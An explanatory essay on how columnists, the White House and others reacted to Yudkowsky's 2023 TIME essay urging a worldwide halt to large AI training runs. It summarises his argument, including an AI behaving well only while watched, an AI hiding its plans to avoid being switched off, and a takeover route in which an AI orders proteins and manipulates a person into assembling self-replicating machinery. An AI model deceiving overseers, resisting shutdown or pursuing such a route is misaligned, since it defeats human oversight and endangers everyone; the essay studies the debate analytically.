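# Opinion-page reactions to the 2023 TIME essay calling for AI development to be shut down

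## What did the TIME essay argue, and what did it ask governments to do?

On 29 March 2023, TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's opinion essay "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". Yudkowsky argued that if anyone used the methods of the time to build an AI much smarter than people, everyone on Earth would die. He asked governments to stop the training of large AI models worldwide and indefinitely, and to be ready to bomb data centers used to break the ban. Columnists and other opinion writers began responding within days.

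The essay came two weeks after OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, responded by asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers worried about machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop on their own. They did not want to end AI research, and looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems that already existed. The letter is dated 22 March, but the institute kept it under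 embargo, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), and Yudkowsky described it as published on the day of his essay. Business Insider reported 1,125 signers at that point, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; the number later passed 31,000.

Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. A self-taught researcher, he had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, and had worked since 2001 on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, describes him as widely regarded as a founder of that field. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the signers, but he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. It discussed "human-competitive" AI, while he was concerned with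 what happens after AI becomes smarter than people.

### Five premises

Yudkowsky was writing for a general magazine and did not number his claims. Five of them carry the argument:

1. A laboratory could train a superhuman AI, meaning one that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, including planning and research, without noticing that it had done so.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, partly because nobody can read its inner workings.
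3. A superhuman system that does not care about people would defeat humanity.
4. Humanity gets only one try, and the safety work could take 30 years.
5. No laboratory has an adequate plan, and no laboratory can stop the race by stopping alone.

Premise 1 follows from how companies build these systems. In a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its answers improve. Nobody programs its abilities by hand, and developers learn what it can do largely by testing it. Yudkowsky wrote only that it "currently seems imaginable" that a laboratory would cross a critical line without noticing, which is the most modest of the five premises. It explains why he wanted to ban training runs and not merely regulate finished products, since an inspection after the run would come too late if the danger arose during it.

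Premise 2 also concerns the numbers inside a model, which Yudkowsky called "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". Engineers can print out every one of them and still be unable to tell which make the model refuse a request or deceive a user, so they cannot check what it is aiming at by looking inside. He granted that somebody could in principle build an AI that cares about people, but argued that nobody knew how. The AI companies largely agreed with him on this, and disagreed about whether anyone would find out in time. Three weeks earlier, the AI company Anthropic had written in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that "we do not yet understand how" to make very advanced systems safe. OpenAI's researchers Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had conceded in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) that they knew of no solution that would keep working as systems grew more capable.

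Yudkowsky also concluded from this ignorance that people might create conscious machines with a claim to rights without ever knowing it. He marked this as an aside. He wrote that the danger depends only on an AI being very good at finding actions that bring about a given outcome, whether or not it is conscious.

For premise 3 he relied mostly on comparisons. Humanity against a hostile superhuman AI would be like a ten-year-old playing Stockfish 15, a chess program far stronger than any human champion, or like the 11th century fighting the 21st. He also asked readers to picture an alien civilization that thinks at millions of times human speed and at first lives inside computers. The obvious weakness of these comparisons is that chess gives both players the same pieces, while an AI in a data center starts without hands, factories or soldiers and has to reach the physical world through people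 who might notice.

Yudkowsky addresses that gap in one sentence of the essay. He writes that some laboratories will make proteins to order from DNA strings sent by email, and that an AI could use them to build artificial life or molecular machinery. This is hard to follow without the longer version in his earlier post *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) A DNA sequence is a recipe for a protein, and proteins fold into shapes that can do mechanical and chemical work. In that version, an AI with internet access designs proteins that will fit together into a tiny factory and orders them from commercial firms. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know who the client is to mix them in a beaker. The factory then builds better machinery, which makes microscopic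 devices that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere into human bloodstreams, and strike everyone at once.

Yudkowsky offered the protein route as a lower bound, based on what he could think of himself, and assumed that a much smarter opponent would find something better. Similarly, a person can be sure of losing to the chess program Stockfish without being able to predict its moves. A critic who shows that the protein route would fail has therefore refuted an example but not yet the premise. Still, the premise requires some route from the data center to the outside world, and the essay discusses this in one sentence.

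The 30 years in premise 4 come from a rough comparison, not a calculation. More than 60 years passed between the first work on artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it does not kill literally everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long. His argument depends more on the claim that there is only one try. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build the next one better, but nobody would be left to learn from a superhuman AI that killed everyone.

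In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had addressed the objection that researchers can make their mistakes on weaker systems first. He argued that they can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill them, and that whatever makes those systems behave well must still work in systems strong enough to do so. Some problems may not appear until systems reach that strength. His main example is deception. An AI that understands that its developers will alter it if it misbehaves has a reason to behave well while they are watching. A weaker AI that lacks this understanding will not show the problem, so good results from testing it would be poor evidence about stronger systems.

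Much of the later disagreement among specialists is about this. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects to see problems coming. Shah acknowledged that something could go wrong when AI systems become able to take over, but he thinks researchers can already use trial and error to work on the underlying problems, such as overseeing a system smarter than its overseers.

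Premise 5 covers both plans and competition. Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's plan was to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework", and he thought that hearing this should be enough to make a sensible person panic. His description is unkind but roughly accurate. Leike, Schulman and Wu proposed to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, and finally build models that do alignment research themselves, while human researchers increasingly shift to reviewing it. The plan depended on such research being easier to check than to produce, and on a model of roughly human ability in this one field being easier to align than a superhuman one. They also listed ways the plan might fail. One was that the weakest models able to help might already be too dangerous to use, which is close to Yudkowsky's objection.

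Yudkowsky was less careful about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, which he wrote had "no plan at all". Three weeks earlier, Krakovna and Shah (2023) had outlined one in *Some high-level thoughts on the DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. Their team planned to steer training away from dangerous models by finding where the process had rewarded behaviour such as deception, and to develop ways of reading a model's internal reasoning and testing it for dangerous abilities. They warned that the outline was neither detailed nor complete and that the company had not endorsed it. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore wrong as written, though the outline does not refute the weaker claim that no laboratory had a plan anyone could rely on. He did not mention Anthropic.

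Yudkowsky's argument about competition is that many people in the industry privately expect a catastrophe but carry on because others would continue if they quit. Each of them is right about that, so nobody stops. Economists call this a collective action problem. The usual remedy is an outside authority that binds everyone at once, so Yudkowsky turned to governments.

He also wrote that many "researchers steeped in these issues" expect that building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions will most likely kill everyone. He linked this claim to a survey by a MIRI colleague, Bensinger (2021), *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, which is weak support for it. Bensinger wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. The median respondent saw a 20 percent chance that too little technical safety research would leave the future drastically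 less valuable than it could have been, and a 30 percent chance that AI systems would do so by not doing what the people deploying them intended. This covers much more than extinction, since a future can be drastically worse than it might have been without anyone dying. Individual answers ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent.

Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens if somebody builds such an AI under present conditions, while the respondents could allow for conditions improving. Even so, the survey shows a divided field, with some members as pessimistic as he was. AI researchers at large were less worried. In a later poll by the research group AI Impacts, half of those who replied put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of power, at 5 percent or more. Even that figure has critics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*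 reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the pessimists' view.

### The demands

Yudkowsky's first demand was an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If the United States began alone, he wrote, China would have to see that the Americans were trying to prevent a disaster rather than gain an advantage. He considered one exception, for AI that works only on biology problems, is not trained on internet text, and never reaches the point of talking or planning, but he would drop it if it complicated matters.

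The essay also asked governments to shut down all existing large GPU clusters, the groups of linked processors on which companies train AI models, and to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a system. The cap would have to fall year by year. Researchers keep finding training methods that get the same abilities out of less computation, so a fixed cap would permit more and more capable models. Yudkowsky had made the underlying argument in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that if the leading laboratories merely held back, they would delay the disaster until weaker groups could cause it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

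The essay called for international agreements to keep the work from moving abroad, and for governments to track every GPU sold. The open letter's signers similarly wanted regulators to track "large pools of computational capability". Yudkowsky did not say how large a training run had to be for the ban to apply, where the ceiling should start, or who would decide that it was safe to lift the ban.

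The passages on enforcement drew most of the later attention. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence services found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He said diplomats should make it explicit that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that countries with nuclear weapons should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to reduce the risk from large training runs. He published clarifications of these passages on 30 and 31 March.

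How reasonable this sounds depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extinction is. Suppose a strike on a rogue data center has a one in ten chance of setting off a nuclear war that kills half of the world's eight billion people, which makes the expected death toll 400 million. Someone who thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that the data center will otherwise almost certainly kill everyone would expect far fewer deaths with the strike than without it. For someone who puts that chance at 5 percent, the expected deaths are equal, counting only people now alive and assuming the strike works. A reader who rejects premise 3 or premise 4 has no reason to consider the airstrikes at all.

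### What Yudkowsky left out

Premise 3 concerns an AI that does not care about people. Most things that are indifferent to people leave them alone, so indifference alone does not explain why a very capable AI would kill anyone. The essay's only explanation is an old saying of Yudkowsky's that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else." The saying relies on two arguments that he did not set out. The standard source for both is Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

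The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to the thesis, this AI need not come to see its goal as silly, though people tend to assume that a sufficiently clever machine would. Greater intelligence makes it better at working out how to get more paperclips but gives it no reason to pursue something else, just as a better route planner doesn't change where its user is going.

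Instrumental convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals because, as Bostrom argues, those are useful for almost anything. A machine built to make paperclips, for example, needs metal, energy and money. It also has to stay switched on to keep making them, so it has reason to hide its plans from anyone who might turn it off. These needs would be much the same if its goal were to prove theorems or cure a disease. Such a machine could come into conflict with people without disliking them, because they own resources it needs and can turn it off.

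Both claims have critics. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They said its defenders mean general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, when they argue that machines will overtake people, but only skill at finding ways to reach a given goal when they argue that a brilliant machine might be devoted to paperclips. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replied that the argument still holds when the two senses are kept apart.

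In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defended a narrower version of orthogonality, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. This does not mean that a company training a model on human writing and human feedback will produce one. Showing that this is likely requires premise 2, that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they want. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later version of the 2022 post, attributes the danger to orthogonality, the difficulty of alignment, and instrumental convergence. In TIME, Yudkowsky argued for the difficulty of alignment and assumed the other two.

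The essay gave newcomers the conclusion, the airstrikes and the emailed DNA, but not the reasoning that connects indifference to extinction. Yudkowsky linked to the original *AGI Ruin*, but that post assumed readers already knew both ideas and why they were true, and told anyone who did not to find a different introduction. A few weeks after the essay, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) set out "the basics" in ten points, because the older post had focused on technical problems. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at length in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

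Yudkowsky also expressed grief and anger. He quoted an email that his partner had sent him on 16 March about a child named Nina, who had lost a tooth in the same week that GPT-4 was passing exams. He wrote of the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking that she will not get to grow up. He returned to Nina after the passage on nuclear war, writing that if governments did what he asked, he and his partner would hold each other and say that a miracle had happened. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had boasted of making Google "dance" by adding AI to the Bing search engine, and Yudkowsky wrote that chief executives do not talk like this "in a sane world". He called the industry's position stupid and an undignified way for Earth to die, and he called anyone who spoke of arms races a fool.

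Yudkowsky also did not hedge his forecast, calling the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen" rather than a remote possibility, and he ended by repeating the demand to shut it all down. He defended this bluntness in the essay, arguing that people who react sensibly on first hearing of the danger deserve to know how bad things are, and that politicians will not pass measures this drastic unless they understand that their own children will die too. Later writers attacked the certainty and the tears, often at greater length than they discussed any of the five premises.

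## Who responded in the first weeks, and who took the essay seriously?

In the last days of March 2023, opinion writers could respond to both the open letter and Yudkowsky's essay, but some responded only to the letter. The Wall Street Journal columnist Peggy Noonan, in *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, wanted AI development to stop for a few years instead of six months, and proposed a world congress to discuss it. Her position is closer to Yudkowsky's demand than anything in the table below, but she did not mention him or his essay. She distrusted the people building AI, whom she called morally and ethically shallow, and expected the technology to be "as benign or malignant as its creators," whereas Yudkowsky's second premise implies that good people would fail too. Ronald Bailey (2023), writing in the libertarian magazine Reason on 30 March, opposed the pause in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve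 Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* and did not mention Yudkowsky either.

The table therefore covers only signed opinion pieces from spring 2023 that named the essay, or named Yudkowsky and discussed his proposals. It leaves out news reports and personal blogs, though some bloggers responded to the essay immediately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed it alongside the open letter in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, and Pollack (2023) asked in *Skyfall* whether the essay was scaremongering or whether everyone should be as worried as its author.

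Most of the pieces came from general web searches for the essay and its author. A few more searches, for the New York Times, the Washington Post, Reason, City Journal and Noonan by name, found no column in the Times or the Post. The searches did not cover British papers or magazines by name, and a writer missing from the table may still have responded to the essay. The sample is too small and unsystematic to estimate what share of columnists took the essay seriously.

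Five pieces qualify, the last only barely. The earliest was David Strom's *Does artificial intelligence doom us all?* (2023), written for Hot Air, a conservative American site. Mike Solana, a technology investor, attacked Yudkowsky in *Robots Are Racist* (2023), which ran in Solana's own publication, Pirate Wires. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favors light regulation, also attacked Yudkowsky in *On Pausing AI* (2023), on Technology Liberation Front, a group blog about technology policy. The historian Niall Ferguson wrote *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* for Bloomberg Opinion. Bailey (2023) returned to the subject in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* for Reason's July issue, which went online a day after spring ended.

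| Writer | Outlet | Date (2023) | Verdict | Airstrikes mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Strom | Hot Air | 30 March | Danger plausible, ban impossible | Yes |
| Mike Solana | Pirate Wires | 6 April | Hostile | Yes |
| Adam Thierer | Technology Liberation Front | 7 April | "Quite insane" | Yes |
| Niall Ferguson | Bloomberg Opinion | 9 April | Danger real, ban hopeless | No |
| Ronald Bailey | Reason | 22 June | Dismissive | Yes |

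All five outlets are American, and four of them are conservative, libertarian or friendly to the technology industry. That may reflect the searches used to find these pieces more than the range of outlets that responded.

Thierer and Bailey discussed Yudkowsky only briefly. Thierer took him to be open to using nuclear weapons, called this insane, and spent the rest of his post on the six-month pause. He argued that existing law, such as civil rights statutes and the power to recall defective products, could deal with problems as they arose.

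Bailey's June column largely repeats his March column, with Yudkowsky added. In both, he lists predictions of disaster that did not come true, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and concludes that people learn by trial and error. In March he was answering a letter that asked developers to be confident of good results before going ahead. The argument is weaker against Yudkowsky's essay, because Yudkowsky says there will be no second trial.

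Bailey also accidentally made the essay sound absurd. He quoted Yudkowsky's call to "shut it all down" and followed it directly with "If we actually do this, we are all going to die," which suggests that the shutdown would kill everyone. In the essay, "this" means building superhuman AI.

### The question at the White House

A reporter asked about the essay at a White House briefing on Thursday 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published it. The question went to press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre, not to President Biden as some later accounts say. The official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records the exchange near the end of the briefing and identifies the questioner only as "Peter". He was Fox News White House correspondent Peter Doocy, according to the network's *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

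Doocy began with the open letter, saying that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the government to regulate AI and asking whether it would. Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published the previous October, and said a "comprehensive process" was under way. Doocy then told her that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She repeated that there was a process and added, "We have seen the letter."

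Finally, he asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking the matter very seriously and that she did not want to get ahead of its findings. She then thanked him for the drama. The next reporter apologized for raising "a little more serious topic", Russia's detention of the American journalist Evan Gershkovich.

The essay came up in the briefing room without mention of its title, its author's name or its discussion of airstrikes. Jean-Pierre did not address its claims and responded instead about the open letter, whose signers had not predicted that everyone would die. Doocy's question about self-awareness also misread the essay, since Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on an AI being conscious. Fox News reported that Jean-Pierre later referred its questions to the National Security Council, which had not commented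 more than 24 hours afterwards.

The confusion of the two documents then appeared in the British press. In The Independent, Asher (*Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, 2023) reported Jean-Pierre as saying in the exchange that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute", as if Yudkowsky's colleagues had written it. He also wrongly dated the briefing to Friday.

At least one opponent of a pause disliked the laughter. In a piece excerpted in RealClearBooks' *Open the AI Doors* (2023), a writer who covers AI and has a technical background "saw nothing to chuckle at". The writer worried that dire warnings might lead governments to halt a technology that could greatly improve people's lives, not that Yudkowsky's forecast was right. That worry is a reason to take an argument seriously even if you think it is wrong. RealClearBooks carried the opening without a byline, so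 the piece is not in the table.

The mood changed within about two months. At the end of May, the heads of the three leading AI laboratories joined many researchers in signing a one-sentence statement. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but did not call for a shutdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #14* that nobody laughed when a reporter raised the question of extinction at the White House again.

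Strom and Ferguson both quoted the same sentence as Doocy, along with Yudkowsky's remark that this was "the obvious thing that would happen". An essay in Skeptic magazine, *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, opened with the same passage. Fewer writers quoted his reasons. Strom included the passage on the 30 years of safety work and the single try, but Ferguson, Thierer and Bailey did not.

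### David Strom's resigned agreement

Strom wrote that Yudkowsky "seems insane" at first, then pointed out that many others shared his view. He asked whether we are close to building an AI with general abilities, what it would mean, and whether it would be good or bad, and answered "I don't know" to all three. But he let Yudkowsky speak at length, which few others did, and tried to work out for himself whether the threat made sense.

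Strom's own scenario relied on hacking rather than emailed DNA. Computers run the industrial infrastructure, he reasoned, and many of them are connected to the internet, so an AI working at enormous speed could fight human security experts for control of it. He would bet on the AI. This scenario is easier to picture than a protein factory in a beaker, but it is a weaker argument for human extinction. An AI that seized the power grid could cause terrible harm, but it would need the grid itself, and Strom did not explain how it would get from there to killing every human being.

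He also wondered whether this was a scare like the one he thought activists had worked up over climate change. He concluded that it was "hard to say" and added, as a reason for caution, that people can adapt to a warmer climate but not to extinction.

Strom then reproduced the essay's list of demands, including airstrikes, and replied that it wasn't going to happen, though he didn't object to bombing a data center. He argued that somebody somewhere would keep developing AI, that chipmakers would keep improving the graphics processors that video games also use, and that the potential gains were too large to give up. Governments had failed to stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or more dangerous, and which he considered useless. He thought AI would be even harder to stop because its benefits might be unlimited.

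Strom's argument about whether governments would agree to a ban does not answer Yudkowsky's claim that a superhuman AI would kill everyone. Strom conceded that it might, ending by saying that AI was the future and human beings "may or may not be."

### Niall Ferguson's column

Ferguson made the fullest sympathetic case. He was a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a regular Bloomberg columnist, and had come across Yudkowsky's work while researching *Doom*, his book about catastrophes. Bloomberg also supplied his column to other publications, including the magazine Financial Advisor.

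Ferguson opened with the prediction that everyone will die and asked, "Do I have your attention now?" He wrote that Yudkowsky was "not some random Cassandra" and presented him as a man with a long record on the subject. He recalled Yudkowsky's warning that someone might create a hostile AI without meaning to, and Yudkowsky's joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Ferguson was suspicious of AI's defenders, who all seemed to have money in it, and most of whom admitted that machines cleverer than people carried some risk. He had no investments in AI, and he didn't think it could write a better biography of Henry Kissinger than he could.

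Ferguson then compared AI with nuclear and biological weapons, two fields where people understood early that research could lead to mass death. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons, and the superpowers eventually cut their arsenals. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviet Union never stopped its research. These efforts at control took far longer than six months and only partly worked. Ferguson concluded that a short pause would achieve little, and that Yudkowsky's freeze had "about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan."

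The Baruch Plan was a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear research under international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with inspectors free to enter any country. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. Countries that cheated would have been punished, and no member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected the plan, and the arms race followed.

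The Baruch Plan is a closer parallel than Ferguson told his readers, because punishing countries that broke the rules was central to it too. His column doesn't discuss enforcement in either case. It never mentions the airstrikes, so his readers learned that Yudkowsky wanted a global moratorium but not that he would bomb a data center to enforce it. That omission probably made it easier to treat Yudkowsky as a serious witness. It also let Ferguson avoid asking whether a credible threat of force would improve the odds of a ban or make other governments less likely to sign.

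The nuclear history Ferguson cites is a difficulty for Yudkowsky, perhaps a bigger one than Ferguson noticed. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was worthwhile even though it only partly succeeded, because a world with nine nuclear powers is safer than one with 40. But if a single superhuman AI would kill everyone, a treaty that stops most countries is not much better than none. Ferguson added that private companies now do most AI development. They produced 32 significant machine-learning models in 2022, compared with three from universities, and global private investment had reached $92 billion. "Good luck turning all that off," he wrote. The figures could also support the opposite conclusion, since 32 models is not many for governments to track.

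Ferguson agreed with the essay but changed its argument. He wrote that the "only real difference" between it and the open letter was that Yudkowsky doubted anyone could devise an international regulatory framework in half a year. But Yudkowsky's 30-year estimate was for alignment, a technical problem that a perfect treaty would not solve. Ferguson also described the demand as a freeze on AI research and development in general, which is broader than the ban on large training runs that Yudkowsky proposed. He took the essay to mean that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, although Yudkowsky had ranked AI as the greater danger.

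Ferguson made a larger change in the second half, where he narrowed the subject to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. He said they were not dangerous at all on the surface, but the more he read about GPT-4, the more it seemed to him an "inhuman intelligence" that people had trained to sound human. He thought of *The Dark Forest*, Liu Cixin's novel in which a more advanced alien civilization sets out to invade Earth, and wrote that "we are building the aliens". Yudkowsky had also used an alien civilization as a comparison, so their views were still close at this point.

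Ferguson suggested that the aliens might turn on us because the models learn from text full of warnings about man-made climate change, and the obvious solution to that problem is to get rid of people. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, but the AI in Yudkowsky's essay has no such motive and is indifferent to people. The essay barely explained why indifference would be deadly, and Ferguson, a friendly and well-read columnist, supplied a motive that the essay did not contain.

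Ferguson then dropped the idea of a hostile machine almost entirely. He wrote that an AI would not need killer robots, because by imitating people it could drive them mad one by one and push whole societies into civil war. He cited a Belgian father of two who had killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about climate change. He also quoted a Hoover colleague, Manny Rincon-Cruz, who said that language models manipulate neither atoms nor bits but "manipulate us". Ferguson thought GPT-5 would give people new means to tear each other apart, rather than "decide" to wipe them out. He expected faked material to flood the 2024 American election, and told doubters to email Yudkowsky and check that the reply really came from him.

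Mass manipulation is a danger worth a column, and the signers of the open letter had already raised concerns about machine-made propaganda. But it has little to do with the essay that Ferguson began with, because it doesn't require superhuman AI and people could recover from it. A ban on large training runs would also do little to prevent it. The chatbot in the Belgian case ran on GPT-J, a freely available model much weaker than GPT-4, which people could have used without violating a moratorium. Ferguson had already said that a freeze would fail, but he proposed no alternative.

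## What form did the ridicule take, and did it contain an argument?

Ferguson treated Yudkowsky respectfully, but his column quotes some of the people who mocked him. Mockery can be about a claim, the person making it, or how he puts it, and only the first bears directly on whether superhuman AI would kill everyone. Most of the mockery in spring 2023 was about the person, though some of it hinted at an argument that the writer did not develop.

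### Mike Solana's column

The longest piece of mockery was Mike Solana's *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, the lead item of his weekly digest for Pirate Wires. Solana disliked the open letter too. He called it a "clown car crash" and listed some of its fake signatures, including one from the rapper Ja Rule. He then summed up Yudkowsky's essay as arguing that a greater risk of nuclear war "is preferable to the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot." Yudkowsky wanted to stop companies from training successors to GPT-4, and had not written that GPT-4 itself would kill anyone.

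Much of Solana's column compares concern about AI to a religion. He calls Yudkowsky a "nerd king" and a "purported savior", and his readers a "cultish audience". He means the rationalists, a community centered on the San Francisco Bay Area that grew up largely around Yudkowsky's writings on how to reason well. Solana describes a computer scientist remarking on how religious these mostly atheist people sounded, and an evolutionary psychologist replying that the computer scientist had his own faith, in an AI utopia. Solana names neither man and does not discuss the reply, though it suggests that either side can easily make this comparison.

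The science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) called Yudkowsky a "tech cult guru" in April and wrongly listed him as a participant in the open letter. In an earlier Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan compared Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines to the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead. He found both preposterous things for a smart person to believe.

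The cult comparison is about the person making the claim, and it doesn't refute any of the five premises, because people can hold a true belief with religious fervor. It does bear on Yudkowsky's statement that many researchers steeped in the subject share his expectation, since followers who agree with their leader are not independent witnesses. But the survey he linked to found a sharply divided field, which we would not expect if the researchers were a cult.

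Solana argued that people in the technology industry said AI would kill everyone partly to gain status. Fearing AI in public, he wrote, had become "a safe way to peacock some unique insight into intelligence itself," though he allowed that some of the fear was sincere. His theory might explain why the belief spread, and if people repeat a claim to look clever, its popularity is little evidence that it is true. But he offered no evidence that vanity, rather than the arguments, had persuaded them. Expressing the fear was also not obviously safe in the week of the essay, when reporters and the press secretary laughed at Yudkowsky's forecast in the White House briefing room.

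Solana addressed the claim itself when he responded to Yudkowsky's sentence about emailed DNA. "So, magic, basically, is what we're talking about," he wrote. This dismisses the first half of Yudkowsky's sentence too quickly, since laboratories were already making proteins to order. It is fairer to the second half, where the AI uses those proteins to reach "postbiological molecular manufacturing". Nobody had built such machinery, and Yudkowsky gave TIME's readers no reason to think anyone could.

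Yet Solana immediately agreed with Yudkowsky that a sufficiently advanced AI would be too intelligent to predict, and that people cannot conceive of what it might want or do. If so, calling one imagined route magic does little to show that no route exists. Solana could also have built a better objection on this concession by asking how, if nobody can conceive of what such a machine would want, Yudkowsky knows that it would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's answer rests largely on instrumental convergence, which the essay left out.

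He also conceded that he saw "a great deal of risk" in AI, and he had been writing about it for a year. He agreed that it is dangerous and stupid to produce something fundamentally incomprehensible, which is close to Yudkowsky's second premise, and he wanted AI companies to be more open about what they were building. He thought Yudkowsky raised an interesting question about whether it is wrong to make possibly sentient machines work for us.

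Solana's real disagreement was about evidence. He wrote that the only thing anyone knew to exist was "a very powerful mirror, trained on human language," that could do most legal work. He argued that Yudkowsky had no inside knowledge of what OpenAI was building and was playing with the same chatbot as everyone else. If someone produced real evidence of an impending apocalypse, Solana would be willing to say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds." This serious position deserved more of the column. But Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that did not yet exist, and he thinks decisive evidence about them would arrive too late to use. Solana could fairly reply that this makes the forecast very hard to refute, and that people should be wary of such forecasts when acting on them requires such large sacrifices.

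### If they believed it, would they be violent?

Solana also tried to show that people who predict extinction do not mean it. He approached this through abortion, which he considers wrong but a gray area, and so supports the right to choose. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Anyone who truly believed that a building down the street was a factory for killing newborn babies would use violence to stop it.
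2. Most people who call abortion murder do nothing of the kind. Only the ones who plant pipe bombs at clinics act as if they believed it.
3. So most of them do not believe what they say.
4. People who say that AI will kill everyone do not attack AI engineers either. Yudkowsky mostly goes on podcasts.
5. So they do not believe what they say, which "calls most of their prescription into question."

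Economists call the underlying idea revealed preference, meaning that what people do is better evidence of what they want or believe than what they say. The argument's weak step is its first, that a believer would use violence. A believer would first ask whether violence would work, as well as whether it was right. An attack that does nothing to prevent the harm has no benefit to weigh against the killing, however terrible the harm.

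To someone who accepts the five premises, private violence looks useless. Yudkowsky had written in TIME that many researchers carry on because others will continue if they quit. If someone killed those researchers or burned down their building, other laboratories would likewise go on training models, with better security. Governments, whose cooperation a worldwide ban needs, would be less inclined to listen to the people asking for a treaty.

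The analogy is also weaker than it looks. A clinic bomber can imagine that closing one clinic will save particular lives, but if any laboratory's superhuman AI would kill everyone, stopping one laboratory saves nobody unless the others stop too. Someone who sincerely believes Yudkowsky's argument therefore has less reason to turn to private violence than someone who sincerely believes abortion is murder, and many people in both groups would refuse to kill on moral grounds anyway. Yudkowsky had distinguished lawful from unlawful force the day after the essay appeared, writing that he did not endorse shooting a city councilor over zoning laws he thought were wrong.

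None of this proves that Yudkowsky was sincere, but Solana's own method suggests he was. Yudkowsky had spent about twenty years on the problem, which is better evidence of his preferences than a few podcasts are. In the same paragraph, Solana mentioned people who warn about global warming and buy waterfront property on Martha's Vineyard. That is a better test of sincerity, because those buyers could act on their stated belief without harming anyone else. The equivalent test for AI is whether people who expect extinction soon still save for retirement. Even if the answer showed that they were insincere, their forecast could still be true.

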